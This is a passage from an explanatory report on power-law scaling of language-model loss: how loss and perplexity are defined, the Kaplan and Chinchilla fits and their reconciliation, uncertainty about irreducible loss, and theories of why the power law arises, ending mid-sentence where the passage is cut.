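# Power-law loss scaling and whether larger neural networks hit diminishing returns in capability

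## What is loss, and what would diminishing returns mean?

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure finds these numbers automatically. Language models, the networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, get better at predicting text as the number of parameters grows. The improvement follows a very regular pattern, called a scaling law, in which each extra parameter helps less than the one before. People disagree about whether this also means that each extra parameter adds less intelligence, partly because scaling laws describe a quantity called the loss, which is not a measure of intelligence, and partly because people mean different things by "diminishing returns".

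### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how such a model is trained. Its parameters start at random values. At each position in a passage, the model assigns probabilities to the next token based on the tokens before it. A formula called the loss scores how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually followed. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and the training program adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that makes the passage more probable. The hope is that regularities that help the model predict one passage will also help it predict the next.

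This stage is pretraining, and its result is the base model. Its scale has three measures. N is the number of parameters, and "size" below means N. D is the number of tokens in the training text. C, or compute, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. In an ordinary network, C grows roughly with N times D, since the network uses every parameter to process every token. "Scaling up" can mean increasing any of the three, which causes some confusion, because training a larger network on the same text is a different experiment from training it on more text.

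A base model continues text and does little else reliably. Post-training turns it into a system that reasons, follows instructions and acts. This stage includes reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that pass some test, such as having the correct answer. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) argues roughly that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply that knowledge. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, puts even more weight on pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), writing that the many other methods in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. If that is right, the predictor's score deserves close attention.

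### Loss and perplexity

The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of T tokens,

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the positions t. The unit is the nat. Other names for the same quantity are cross-entropy and log-perplexity.

Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and the model starts from "I", so it has three tokens to predict. The probabilities in this example are invented.

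| Tokens so far | Next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.912 |

The last column adds up to 6.908, and dividing by three gives a loss of 2.303 nats. The loss uses logarithms because they turn a product of probabilities into a sum. Here the product is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.02, or one in a thousand, which is the probability the model gave the three words together. A perfect predictor would give every token a probability of 1 and have a loss of zero. A confident mistake produces a large loss, such as 9.2 nats for a token when the model gave the true token a probability of 0.0001.

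Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it gives the same information on a different scale. Here it is e raised to the power 2.303, which is 10, meaning that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. If a better model doubled the probability of "chocolate" to 0.04 and changed nothing else, the loss would fall to 2.07 and the perplexity to about 7.9.

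Loss can also be understood in terms of compression. With logarithms to base 2, the sum for a text is the smallest number of bits in which someone who has the model could store that text and recover it exactly. The three words above would take about ten bits. Greene concludes that pretraining directly optimizes a model's ability to compress its data. A loss figure therefore depends on the text and on how it is split into tokens, so comparing two models' losses per token makes sense only when the text and the tokenization are the same.

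A model can have lower loss than another and still get fewer answers right. Suppose two models answer the same two questions, each with two possible answers. One model gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and the other gives them 0.51 and 0.51. The second model gives the correct answer the higher probability both times and the first does so only once, yet the first has the lower loss, 0.51 against 0.67. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) covers the general case, in which greater confidence improves a model's perplexity only if its accuracy has risen to match.

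Text is also partly unpredictable. Nobody could be sure that the next word was "chocolate" and not "coffee". The part of the loss that no model could remove is called the irreducible loss, and the rest is the reducible loss.

### Power laws, and what the axes do to them

A power law is a relation y = a·xᵖ, with a and p constant. Multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor. When the power is negative, y falls as x grows; Wolfe, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, calls this an inverse power law and notes that it is the usual form in work on language models. For loss and size one can write

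reducible loss = a·N^(−α),

where α is the scaling exponent. The smaller α is, the more slowly loss falls.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in size removes a fifth of the reducible loss, which makes α about 0.097.

| Parameters | Reducible loss (nats) | Fall since the row above | Fall per extra billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.000 | | |
| 10 billion | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
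| 100 billion | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.0018 |
| 1 trillion | 0.512 | 0.128 | 0.00014 |

On linear axes, with the trillion-parameter network one meter to the right of zero, the smallest network sits at one millimeter, the next at one centimeter and the third at ten centimeters. Almost three quarters of the fall in loss happens within those first ten centimeters, and the curve is nearly flat over the remaining ninety. Anyone who saw only this plot would conclude that making networks larger had stopped helping well before a trillion parameters.

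On logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, the four networks are evenly spaced. Each step to the right lowers the logarithm of the loss by the same amount, so the points lie on a straight line that shows no sign of leveling off. Goldstein, in *Scaling laws*, singles out straight lines like this, over many orders of magnitude, as the non-obvious part of the finding, and they appear for N, for D and for C. Both pictures are correct, but the straight line makes it easy to forget how much larger the network must be for each improvement. In the invented example, halving the reducible loss takes a network about 1,300 times larger. The philosopher Toby Ord begins his case against scaling, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, with how deceptive such graphs can be.

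Only the reducible part of the loss forms a straight line. If an irreducible loss of, say, 1.5 nats were added to every row, the total would level off toward that value on logarithmic axes too.

A power law is also easy to confuse with a log-linear gain, in which a score changes by a constant amount, rather than a constant proportion, each time size is multiplied by the same factor. The falls in the table shrink from 0.200 to 0.160 to 0.128, whereas in a log-linear gain they would be equal. This difference can be hard to see over a short range.

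### Why the question arises

Much of the interest in size comes from a comparison with brains. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book on machine intelligence, puts the argument simply: metabolism and the size of the skull limit how many neurons a brain can have, and the skull has to fit through a birth canal, whereas "AIs could be built on the scale of buildings or cities or larger". The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues likewise in the book *Superintelligence*; in the summary that *Superintelligence 5* gives of the relevant chapter, machines could use many more components than a brain confined to a skull. Biology may be even less forgiving than this, since Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports research suggesting that, even with the birth canal out of the way, the energy that neurons use and the noise in their chemical signals would soon block further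 improvement. The objection is that room to grow is worth little if growth buys little. *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, an essay comparing networks with brains, calls power-law scaling "actually pretty bad", because a model with twice the parameters or twice the data does not perform twice as well, and ties this to whether a machine could make itself rapidly more intelligent. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, names the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning what a mind gains by spending its intelligence on becoming more intelligent, as the key issue for any such explosion. (Size is not the only advantage on offer. *Plenty of Room Above Us* also lists speed and the ability to edit one's own workings, and poor returns to size would leave those standing.)

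### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

In the usual economic sense, returns diminish when each added unit of input yields a smaller gain than the last. This report calls this *shrinking gains*. In Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* (November 2024), the economist Scott Sumner suggested that someone who has absorbed ten well-chosen economics books and then reads a hundred more will surely not know ten times as much economics, and probably not even twice as much. Shrinking gains in loss follow from the formula, because one more parameter lowers the loss by roughly α·a·N^(−α−1), which shrinks as N grows for any positive α.

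Smaller improvements in loss do not necessarily mean smaller gains in intelligence. "Twice as well" has no meaning until someone specifies what to count, and nats are only one option. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* runs into this problem. Human brains vary in volume by less than a factor of two, so a scaling law for brains would predict tiny differences between people, yet some people make scientific discoveries that most could not. One explanation the essay considers is that, near the human level, a very small fall in loss makes many new tasks solvable, so that the number of solvable tasks might even grow in proportion to parameters. Another is that human differences have little to do with brain size and come from harmful mutations, in which case they are not evidence about scaling. The essay leans toward a mixture of the two, but the human evidence does little to decide between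 them.

Shrinking gains also don't imply a ceiling. A commenter on the same essay points out that a quantity growing with the logarithm of its input has no upper limit, even though each added unit of input contributes less than the one before, while gains that shrink exponentially add up to a finite total. Reducible loss has a floor at zero, but that doesn't settle whether ability has a corresponding ceiling.

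In a long reply to Sumner's post, Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about scaling, focused on a second meaning of diminishing returns. Sumner had cited a Bloomberg report that an OpenAI model, known internally as Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes. Gwern answered that people in the field should already have known that gains shrink: "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." Developers had measured the power laws and used them to plan their models. In Gwern's view, the rumors mattered only because they suggested results worse than the power laws predicted. Gwern's later note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* defines this second meaning, which this section calls a *shortfall from trend*, as "worse than extrapolation of the known scaling power laws".

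The invented table predicts a reducible loss of 0.41 for a network of ten trillion parameters. A measured loss of 0.41 would be a small gain for an enormous expense, but it would match the trend, while 0.47 would fall short of it. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern's essay on OpenAI's GPT-3, a network more than ten times larger than any before it, reports that the increase in size did not meet the "diminishing or negative returns" that many had expected. That would contradict the fact that returns have always diminished if the phrase is read in Sumner's sense, but not if it means returns below the trend.

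It is hard to establish that a model has fallen short of the trend, because a model can disappoint in several ways, which Gwern lists in a reply to Sumner. Training may have gone wrong. The new model may have had only ten times the compute of its predecessor, rather than the hundred times that separated earlier generations, in which case the trend predicts modest gains. The model may predict text as well as it should while its scores on reasoning tests don't improve, or the scores may improve while users notice no difference. Only some of these would be bad news for someone hoping for continued rapid progress.

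The remaining meaning of diminishing returns is *poor value*, where a gain is real and exactly on trend but worth less than it costs. In an older estimate from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to about 75%. Spending another $900 million would apparently raise it only to about 80%, and a trillion-dollar model would reach only 90%. These forecasts were out of date almost at once, because people had found better ways to use existing models and record pass rates already exceeded the forecasts.

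Whether five points of pass rate are worth 900 million dollars depends on the value of the additional working programs and on the price of compute, which changes. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that the compute in a scaling law is an abstract count of the model's work that omits many details of how machines do that work, so the practical burden depends on more than the count. Better chips or software can make the same step along the curve cheaper, and Lu holds that AI progress has stayed economically meaningful despite diminishing returns. Gwern told Sumner that animating the icon on a browser tab now takes more computation than the moon landings did, which is a very poor return per operation, yet computers matter far more to the world than they did then.

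## How fast does loss fall as networks grow?

OpenAI reported in 2020 that doubling a language model's parameters cut its loss by about 5%. A formula that DeepMind fitted two years later predicts that doubling a 70-billion-parameter model cuts its loss by about 1%. Researchers get such figures by training many networks of different sizes, recording each one's final loss and fitting a curve to the results. Most of the disputes since then have been about the curve and about how much of the loss no network can remove.

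### The first measurements

According to *Scaling laws literature review* (Villalobos, 2023), the modern study of scaling laws arguably began at the Chinese technology company Baidu with *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017). The Baidu team studied translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field they trained a leading network design on subsets of a dataset, each roughly twice as large as the last, and looked for the network size that did best on each subset. From theory, they expected error to fall as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. They found a power law in all four fields, but the exponents were much smaller, and smallest in language. Speech recognition had an exponent of 0.299, so ten times the data halves the error. Models that predict text word by word had an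 exponent of 0.066, so halving the loss takes about 39,000 times the data.

Better network designs did not make the loss curve steeper. Two quite different designs for word prediction gave almost the same exponent, and changes such as adding layers only moved the whole curve up or down.

Hestness and colleagues also sketched how they expected error to change as training data grows. With very little data, a network can only guess. Error then falls as a power law over a long range before leveling off at an irreducible value. They had seen this leveling off only in toy problems.

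### Kaplan's power laws

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the effect of size directly. They trained transformers, the network design behind today's language models, with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The shape of the network hardly mattered: at a fixed number of parameters, loss varied by only a few percent across a wide range of depths and widths. For networks with plenty of data and training time, they fitted

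L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³,

and they found similar laws for data and for compute. The last two columns below follow from the exponents.

| Quantity increased | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 0.076 | 5.1% | about 9,000 times |
| Tokens (D) | 0.095 | 6.4% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute (C), divided in the best way | 0.050 | 3.4% | about 1 million times |

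The formula predicts a loss of 2.30 nats per token for a network of 1.5 billion parameters and 2.19 for one twice that size. Reaching 1.15 would take about 14 trillion parameters, if it is possible at all. The formula has no term for irreducible loss, so it predicts that a large enough network could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend leveling off, but they knew it eventually had to, because text is partly unpredictable. Their own equations also implied this. They calculated that efficient training adds data so slowly that the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two predictions meet at around a trillion parameters and 1.7 nats per token, though they warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They conjectured that 1.7 might be a rough estimate of the irreducible loss.

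The rates in the table also hold only while nothing else limits performance. When Kaplan and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and enlarged the network, or the reverse, they found "a regime of diminishing returns". Gains shrink faster in this regime than under the power law itself, where every doubling of network size still cuts the loss by 5%. With the dataset fixed at 22 billion tokens, their joint formula for N and D predicts a loss of 2.31 for the 1.5-billion-parameter network and no lower than 2.00 for a network of any size. They estimated that avoiding this penalty requires roughly five times the data for an eightfold increase in network size.

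### The Chinchilla formula

DeepMind's study was larger. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. (Rosenfeld and colleagues had used the same form earlier, as Villalobos notes.) E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters, however well the network is trained, and B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on only D tokens. The last two terms together are the reducible loss.

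To test their conclusions they built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. For a model of that description the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937 nats.

Almost nine tenths of this loss is irreducible. Doubling N multiplies the size term by 2^(−0.34), or 0.79, and leaves the other terms unchanged, so the loss falls by less than 0.02 nats. If N keeps doubling while the training text stays the same, the loss changes as follows:

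| Parameters | Size term | Total loss | Fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 0.0835 | 1.937 | |
| 140 billion | 0.0660 | 1.919 | 0.0175 |
| 280 billion | 0.0521 | 1.905 | 0.0138 |
| 560 billion | 0.0412 | 1.894 | 0.0109 |
| 1.12 trillion | 0.0325 | 1.886 | 0.0086 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.853 | |

As network size alone increases, the loss approaches but cannot fall below 1.853, which is E plus the data term. Four doublings in size achieve about three fifths of the total reduction in loss possible from increasing size alone on this text.

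Training on more text moves that limit. DeepMind's previous large model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.993. Chinchilla used the same compute to train a network a quarter of the size on more text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. A plot of performance against parameters alone would therefore show the larger network doing worse.

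### Why the two papers disagreed

Kaplan's exponent for size is 0.076 and Hoffmann's is 0.34. Much of the gap comes from E, the irreducible loss, because Kaplan's exponent describes the whole loss and Hoffmann's describes only the part that size can remove. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found in its own fits that leaving out E can easily make an exponent too small by a factor of more than two.

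The Chinchilla formula itself shows how this happens. With unlimited text, its total loss falls from 2.46 to 2.04 between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, which is what a pure power law with an exponent of 0.081 would give. Between 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters the loss falls only from 1.76 to 1.72, and the matching exponent is 0.010. So someone who had measured only the smaller networks could have drawn a straight line with nearly Kaplan's slope through a curve that was about to flatten. (The two teams used different text and split it into tokens differently, so the close match is partly luck.)

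Kaplan and colleagues disagreed with Hoffmann and colleagues about how to spend compute, and the disagreement cost money. Given ten times as much compute, Kaplan's team advised making the network about 5.5 times larger and the training text 1.8 times longer, while Hoffmann's team advised increasing both by a little over three times. Hoffmann's team attributed the difference partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and which developers usually lower gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate schedule for every model. Loss measured partway through a run is higher than the same network would have reached in a run planned to end there, which distorts comparisons between long and short training. Hoffmann's team also pointed out that many of Kaplan's networks had fewer than 100 million parameters. The best loss for a given compute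 curves slightly on logarithmic axes, so trends fitted to very small models differ from those fitted to larger ones.

Later work found a more mundane cause in how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out of N the embedding parameters, a table that converts each token in the vocabulary into numbers the network can use. The table is a small fraction of a large network, but in one of their small networks, with two layers and a width of 128, it holds about 6.4 million parameters against 0.4 million in the rest of the network. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) generated artificial training runs from the Chinchilla formula at Kaplan's model sizes, counted parameters Kaplan's way, and got roughly Kaplan's rule for enlarging networks. Porian and colleagues (2024), as summarized by Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) in *Small-Scale Experiments*,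 also traced the gap to the parameter count, along with how quickly the learning rate warms up and how carefully researchers tune each size of model. All of these choices matter most for small networks like those Kaplan's team used. The Kaplan and Chinchilla papers seem to have described much the same behavior.

### What the replication changed

Chinchilla's constants were also wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered it from a figure in the Chinchilla paper, reading each model's loss from the color of its dot. They then fitted the same formula to 240 of these points. The table compares their constants with DeepMind's unrounded ones, and the lower rows show what each set implies for a model with Chinchilla's size and amount of training text.

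| | Original fit | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (125) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.4 (1293) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Predicted loss | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Reducible loss | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Fall from doubling N | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Fall from doubling D | 0.025 | 0.017 |

DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them up, so it stopped before reaching the best fit. One of the lead authors confirmed the mistake. It also explains why the original paper reported such small margins of error, which Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding the constants for publication also raised the predicted loss for Chinchilla from 1.921 to 1.937, a difference nearly as large as the effect of doubling the network.

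The refit also cleared up an oddity in the original paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the calculus for dividing a fixed amount of compute. Compute is about 6ND, so one can replace D with C/(6N) and look for the N at which the loss stops falling. This happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β,

that is, when 1% more parameters and 1% more text would lower the loss equally. The best number of tokens per parameter then varies with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), which is nearly constant when α and β are close. For Chinchilla, DeepMind's constants make the left side 0.029 and the right side 0.041, so the model should have had far more text. They imply about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20 and its two other methods of estimation supported 20. With the refitted constants the two sides are 0.028 and 0.027, and 20 is about right.

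The last four rows bear most directly on the question of size. The correction barely changed the gain from doubling the network, but it cut the reducible loss by almost a third. Under the refitted formula, unlimited parameters and text together could lower Chinchilla's loss by only 0.157 nats. Halving that remainder would need about seven times the parameters and seven times the text, or nearly 50 times the compute. The sevenfold increase in parameters is far smaller than the 9,000-fold increase that Kaplan's exponent implies, because Kaplan's figure is for halving the whole loss rather than this small remainder.

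### How well do we know the irreducible loss?

E is estimated by fitting the curve, so its value depends on the text, the tokenization and the formula. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) fitted the Chinchilla formula to DeepMind's results on another dataset, C4, and estimated E at about 1.87. Even on a single dataset, the refit's standard error of 0.03 for E is about as large as the reduction in loss from quadrupling Chinchilla's parameters.

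The choice of formula can matter much more than this. In the Chinchilla formula the size and data terms simply add, so a larger network brings the same benefit however much text it trains on. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested that assumption at Meta on two large grids of training runs and found that it fails: increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the two separate gains would suggest. They proposed

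L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E,

which becomes the Chinchilla formula when k = 1. Their fits put k between 0.31 and 0.45. On Meta's own grid, the Chinchilla formula missed the loss of the largest held-out models by 5.2% on average and the new one by 0.7%. At a loss of 2 nats, an error of 5% is a tenth of a nat, which is more than Chinchilla could gain from any increase in size alone. On the other grid, though, the new formula did hardly better on the largest models, and on DeepMind's original measurements k came out much closer to 1.

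Changing the formula lowered the floor, E, from 1.75 to 1.14 on Meta's grid and from 0.45 to 0.03 on the other. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that text is almost perfectly predictable. None of the networks was large enough for its loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss well but give little information about how much of it is a fixed floor and how much is a term that is still falling very slowly. A low floor with a slow decline and a high floor with a faster one look the same over the range that anyone has measured, but they leave very different amounts of improvement for larger networks.

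### How far can the curves be extended?

There is fairly strong evidence that loss follows some kind of power law over the measured range. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* compared power laws with exponential curves, and the power laws had squared errors at least five times smaller in all but one case. Using small networks to predict the loss of large ones is less reliable.

Small networks are hard to measure fairly. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters while varying their hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each scale, no scaling law was visible. A rough one appeared with 64 combinations, and an accurate one took 256. Larger networks were easier to tune. On a model of 134 million parameters, 28% of the settings tried came close to the best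 result, compared with 8% on a model of 4 million. Careless tuning would therefore tend to raise the losses of the smallest networks most, which would exaggerate the benefit of size.

A curve that fits its data well can still predict badly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to part of DeepMind's data and tested it on more expensive runs, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the largest models had lower loss than a single power law plus a constant predicted. The same paper notes that the data do not determine the exponent, because it changes with the assumed loss floor.

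Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much extrapolations can differ between curves that fit the same data about equally well. They took four sets of training runs from earlier papers, fitted the Chinchilla formula by the usual method, and then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, these curves disagreed by a factor of between 14 and 146 about how much compute a given loss would require. Part of the spread arose because the usual method failed to find the best fit, but better fitting does not eliminate it. In an artificial example, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still disagreed by a factor of 75. A large new model's loss is therefore good evidence of a shortfall from trend only if it is higher than all of these curves predict, and their predictions vary widely far beyond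 the measured range.

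## Why does loss follow a power law, and must it continue?

An explanation of the power law might show whether loss will keep falling as it has, which more curve fitting is unlikely to do. One explanation is based on the geometry of the data, another on how often text requires each skill, and a third on how a network packs information into a limited space. All three lead to a power law, but they differ on whether a better network design could make loss fall faster.

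### Cutting up the data manifold

Suppose photographs of a cup on a turntable differ only in the angle of the cup and the brightness of the lamp. Each photograph may contain a million pixels, but two numbers describe it completely. The photographs lie on a manifold, roughly a smooth surface, whose intrinsic dimension d is 2. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) propose that a network reduces its data to such a surface, keeping only the features that matter for its task, and that it then uses its parameters to divide the surface into small regions and make a simple approximation in each.

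Suppose the surface is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the network cuts it into N smaller cubes with sides of length s, so that N = s^(−d). A flat approximation within a cube misses the curvature of the true function, which produces an error proportional to s². Squared error is then proportional to s⁴, and so is the reducible part of the cross-entropy when the errors are small. Since s = N^(−1/d),

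reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d), or α ≈ 4/d.

The exponent shrinks as d grows because the network has to make its regions smaller in every direction, so halving their width takes 2^d times as many regions.

| Dimension d | Increase in N that halves the width of each region | Exponent 4/d | Fall in reducible loss from doubling N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 4 | 94% |
| 4 | 16 times | 1 | 50% |
| 12 | 4,096 times | 0.33 | 21% |
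| 53 | 9 quadrillion times | 0.075 | 5% |

The last two rows roughly match the exponents that DeepMind and OpenAI measured for language. They also suggest why the power law lasts so long. If d is large, even an enormous increase in size changes the regions' width only modestly, so there is little reason to expect an abrupt change in behavior.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this on artificial tasks, in which a random "teacher" network computed outputs from between 2 and 19 inputs and "student" networks of many sizes learned to imitate it. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighboring points in the students' internal activity, and found it was close to 4/α. The same relation held for a small image classifier, but it fit language much less well. OpenAI's exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in a version of GPT-2 with 117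 million parameters. Within a single passage of text they measured about 7, so one number may not describe the surface.

Strictly, 4/d is a lower limit on the exponent, because loss can fall faster when a task has simple structure. When a teacher merely added a function of three inputs to a function of six others, for instance, the students' exponent depended only on the harder of the two parts. A dimension of 90 therefore doesn't contradict the theory, but it does mean that the theory fails to predict the exponent for language. With DeepMind's exponent, which applies only to the reducible loss, 4/α is about 12 and the gap is wider still. (The method for estimating d is also unreliable above about 20.)

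In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extended the argument to data, because more training examples leave smaller gaps between examples on the surface. They call both cases resolution-limited scaling, since either parameters or data limit how finely the network can resolve the surface. In variance-limited scaling, the dataset stays fixed while the network becomes far wider than the data requires. Its predictions approach those of an infinitely wide network, and the remaining difference in loss shrinks in proportion to 1/width whatever the data. Bahri and colleagues confirmed this exponent of 1 across several network designs and datasets. It describes the approach to a limit set by the dataset, so extra size can have almost stopped helping even though the exponent is much larger than 0.34.

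In the resolution-limited case, the exponent depends mostly on the data. When Bahri and colleagues merged the categories in an image-classification task into broader ones, the exponent for dataset size stayed the same, but adding noise to the images changed it substantially. A better model design could steepen the curve only by representing the data in fewer dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan suspect that most designs produce about the same representation, which would explain why transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of language model, have similar exponents.

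On this account, loss keeps falling with size until the network runs short of data or reaches the unpredictable part of the text. Sharma and Kaplan mention that the trend could also end if the surface is shaped like a pancake, with a thin extra dimension that only very large networks can resolve. Reducing loss further would then require dividing the surface along more dimensions, and the exponent would drop.

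### Learning rarer and rarer skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from a different picture, in which a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill that they call quanta. One might be a fact and another a method for adding numbers. A network either has a given skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. They also assume that these frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th most used skill helps with a fraction of tokens

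p(k) ∝ k^(−(α+1)).

If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it applies, the reducible loss after n skills is proportional to the total frequency of the skills that the network has not learned:

p(n+1) + p(n+2) + … ≈ a constant × n^(−α).

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, then n is proportional to N and the reducible loss is proportional to N^(−α).

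At an exponent of 0.34, a network with ten times the skills still has 10^(−0.34), or about 46%, of the reducible loss, and one with a hundred times the skills has 21%. Loss falls this slowly because a skill ten times further down the list is about 22 times rarer. Each tenfold extension of the list adds ten times as many skills as the previous one, but together they remove less than half as much loss.

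Returns measured in skills do not diminish in this model, because the number of skills rises in direct proportion to the number of parameters. The gains in loss shrink only because the loss weights each skill by how often it helps to predict a token, and a rarely used skill can still be important. Recognizing an unusual disease from its symptoms would improve very few predictions on ordinary web text, yet it could save a patient's life. Many rarely used skills could equally be recall of trivia, such as the usernames on a defunct forum, and the model has no term for the value of a skill. To relate skills to parameters, Michaud and colleagues assumed that each skill requires the same number of parameters, so the constant return in skills is not an empirical finding.

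They showed that the mechanism can work in an artificial task made of 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Larger networks learned more of the subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask fell abruptly at a particular network size, while the average loss over all of them fell smoothly.

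The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small model in the open Pythia family predicted confidently, and grouped them by which parameters mattered to each prediction. Many groups had a recognizable theme, such as continuing a numbered sequence. If the groups correspond to skills, their sizes should fall as a power of their rank. Based on how loss fell with size across the Pythia models, the exponent should have been about −1.08. The measured value was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That range also includes −1.34, the value that DeepMind's exponent would imply, so the test could hardly have distinguished one scaling law from another. Most individual tokens also became easier to predict at several model sizes rather than at just one. Michaud and colleagues can explain this if most tokens draw on many skills, but they concede that learning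 might instead be gradual.

The quantization model also predicts that if a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill, the exponent for data should be α/(α+1), or about 0.25 when α is 0.34. DeepMind's published value of 0.28 is fairly close to this, but the replication's corrected value of 0.37 is well above it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the model gives accurate exponents for size but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

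If the model is right, the power law continues as long as there are ever rarer skills to learn. Storing each skill in fewer parameters would lower the whole curve without making it steeper. A steeper curve would require training data in which skill frequencies fall off more quickly.

### Packing features into a limited space

At each step, a transformer represents a token as a list of m numbers, where m is the network's width. These numbers define an arrow in m-dimensional space, and the network uses different directions for different features, such as words or concepts. At most m directions can all be at right angles to one another. A network with a few thousand dimensions and more than fifty thousand tokens to represent must therefore leave out some features or let their directions overlap, so that one feature partly registers as another. Researchers call this overlap "superposition".

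*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) compared the two options in small networks that compressed and reconstructed artificial data. When a network represented only the most common features and ignored the rest, the outcome resembled the quantization model, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. When a network represented all the features with overlaps, the loss came from interference. Geometry limits how small that interference can be. If far more than m directions share an m-dimensional space, the typical squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. The loss therefore fell roughly in proportion to 1/m under three different frequency distributions. The frequencies mattered again only when a few features were far more common than the rest, and the loss then fell faster.

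Real language models seem to overlap their features. In four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the overlaps between tokens shrank roughly in inverse proportion to width. The size-dependent part of the loss fell with width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. The models in DeepMind's study give an exponent of 0.88, since their parameter count grew as about the 2.5th power of their width. Doubling the width thus nearly halves this part of the loss but takes almost six times the parameters. Liu and colleagues suggest that this kind of scaling "is reaching its limits" because it is inefficient, though nothing in the geometry would make the curve flatten early.

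The small networks left out the layers that do most of a transformer's processing. In 2026 Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, added those layers and the training process, and proposed the formula

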